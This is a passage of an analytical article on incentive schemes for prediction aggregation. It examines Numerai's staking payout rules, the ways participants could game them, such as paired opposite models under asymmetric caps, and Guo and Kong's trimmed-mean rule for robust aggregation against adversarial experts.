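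The formula does not support such a strong claim. A model that answers 50% every time always fails, because its log loss only equals the threshold. But a model that answers 50.1% or 49.9% at random passes about 49% of the time on 1,000 cases. If we round p to one half, its expected gain is (s/2)(1/c − 1/e), which is positive whenever c is below e. If a token costs one dollar, a guesser in the example could stake 300 tokens at a confidence of 0.6, ahead of the last bidder. It would win $500 or lose $300, for an average gain of $100 (own calculations).

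The auction therefore deters guessing only if bids on good models use up the prize money first. These bids can be higher than a guesser's, because a model with an 80% chance of passing breaks even at a confidence of 4e, four times the guesser's limit. But every round needs enough good models, backed by enough tokens.

The pass mark also makes the reward improper, even though log loss is proper. Suppose a model is right on 52% of 1,000 cases on average. If its owner reports 52% for the favoured label each time, the model passes about 73% of the time. If the owner reports only 50.1%, it passes about 89% of the time (own calculation). Reports closer to 50% make a narrow pass more likely, so participants have a reason to understate their confidence.

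### The payout rule in 2026

Numerai no longer runs this auction. Participants now choose a stake, and the payout is the stake multiplied by a score, within fixed limits. According to Numerai's *Staking* guide, only staked predictions count in the Meta Model, the combined prediction that the fund trades on. The score is the sum of CORR, which measures how well the predictions match the outcomes, and MMC, which measures what they contribute to the Meta Model. The rule for the main tournament changed several times in 2026.

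| Start | Score | Largest gain per round | Largest loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC | 5% of stake | 5% of stake |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC | 100% | 100% |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC | 200% | 100% |

The January multipliers come from Numerai's newsletter and the 5% limit from its forum post *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?*. Under the old system, one stake covered as many as 24 overlapping rounds, so only a small part of it could be at risk in each round. Since August, each round has had its own stake, and scoring takes 60 days instead of 20. The November rule uses "neutral" versions of both scores.

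When each model is scored alone, a party can be accurate on future cases and still add nothing, for example by submitting the same predictions as everyone else. Paying for MMC corrects this weakness. Numerai's forum post *changing scoring payouts again to mmc only* reported that stakers had earned an average of 30.65% in a year when the Meta Model and the fund did poorly. Participants had met the target that Numerai paid for, but the fund had not benefited.

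The limits in the November rule raise a different problem. *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered*, a post on Numerai's forum, describes an older scheme in which a participant submitted a volatile model and its exact opposite with equal stakes. The gains and losses cancelled, but the winning model could also collect a bonus for its high rank. Numerai ended the bonus in September 2020, partly because such schemes could guarantee a profit.

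When gains can reach 200% and losses stop at 100%, opposite models no longer cancel completely. If one scores +150% and the other −150%, the second loses only 100%, so the pair gains half a stake. The pair never loses money. If a model's score averages zero with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, the pair earns about 0.4% of its money per round, and at 100 points it earns about 7.5%. A single guessing model has the same average return but carries more risk (own calculations, assuming normally distributed scores).

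A further rule, planned for 14 November 2026, would reduce winnings when a model's predictions change a lot between rounds. A model that guesses afresh each round would keep almost none of its gains but take its full losses. A stable model and one that always predicts the opposite would both escape the penalty.

### Outside motives, luck and delay

Payment works only on parties that value it more than the gain from misleading the combiner. Suppose the combiner pays one dollar per case minus the quadratic loss, and a party is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence. Over 1,000 cases it earns $910. If it reverses its answers on the ten cases that involve one firm, it still earns $903.60 (own calculation). A party that values each reversal at more than 64 cents would therefore gain from the attack. As with fresh labels, it would keep nearly all of its weight.

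Luck weakens the incentive over short periods. With 20 fresh labels, a guesser has about a 12% chance of doing at least as well as an honest party with 30% error. With 150 labels, the chance falls to about 0.02% (own calculations). Numerai acknowledges in its guide that random submissions will sometimes score well, and relies on the stake to discourage them.

Honest parties can also lose by bad luck and become cautious. A participant in the forum thread *Alternative payout when negative MMC but positive CORR* reported that several large stakers had switched from their own models to Numerai's public example predictions after a few losses. This is one person's observation, but switching makes sense for anyone who dislikes risk. When parties submit the same predictions, the combiner loses the independent errors that make a vote more accurate than its individual members.

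A bad model can do harm before the labels arrive. Numerai has 64 rounds open at once, so a participant can enter 64 rounds before the first pays out. Daily provisional scores give some warning. A lender that has to wait years to see who defaults would get much less warning, and its parties might have left by then. Locking up stakes for that long would also keep out honest parties with little money.

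In a wager with a fixed total, each party also gains when the others do badly. Under the Weighted-Score Update, a party can raise its share by making a rival's forecasts worse, for instance by withholding a correction to shared data. Numerai saw a milder form of this problem before 2017, when a fixed weekly prize gave participants no reason to help one another or invite friends. Numerai now destroys lost tokens instead of giving them to the winners, so participants no longer gain directly from one another's losses, but it has to fund the winnings itself.

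### Planning for parties that payment cannot influence

A combiner can instead assume that some parties will do as much damage as possible whatever it pays them. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) assume that up to k of n parties are adversaries who know the true label, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate. The rest report honestly and are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra expected loss compared with an ideal combiner that sees only the honest reports and knows how their errors are related.

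Under absolute loss, the best rule is the trimmed mean, which discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With eight parties, one adversary and five votes for +1, it gives +1 a probability of 4/6, or 67%. The rule's worst-case regret depends on the adversaries' share of the group, γ, not their number. The part of the regret due to adversaries is of order γ/(1 − 2γ), which triples when γ rises from one in eight to one in four (own calculation).

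If the combiner has to choose a single label, the best rule discards the same reports and then follows one of the remaining parties at random. This protects against the worst relation between the parties' errors. For example, if either all seven parties are right or exactly four are wrong, and each party is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong in 52.5% of cases, while a randomly chosen party is wrong in only 30% (own calculation). When the parties' errors are independent, however, random choice does much worse than a majority vote.

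Guo and Kong tested their rules on classifiers trained on different parts of CIFAR-10. The rules beat averaging and majority voting most clearly under quadratic loss, though majority voting also did well under absolute loss. The proofs hold only when the adversaries' share is below a limit that depends on how informative the honest reports are. In a broader setting, where the reports and the relations between them vary more, Guo and Kong found that even a small group of adversaries can do serious damage.

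Like equal votes, the trimmed mean ignores past scores, so a party gains no influence by building a better model. Paying the parties separately would give them a reason to improve their models, and Guo and Kong note that suitable payments could replace their assumption that the other parties are honest. The combiner could then set k to cover only the parties it expects to ignore the payment.
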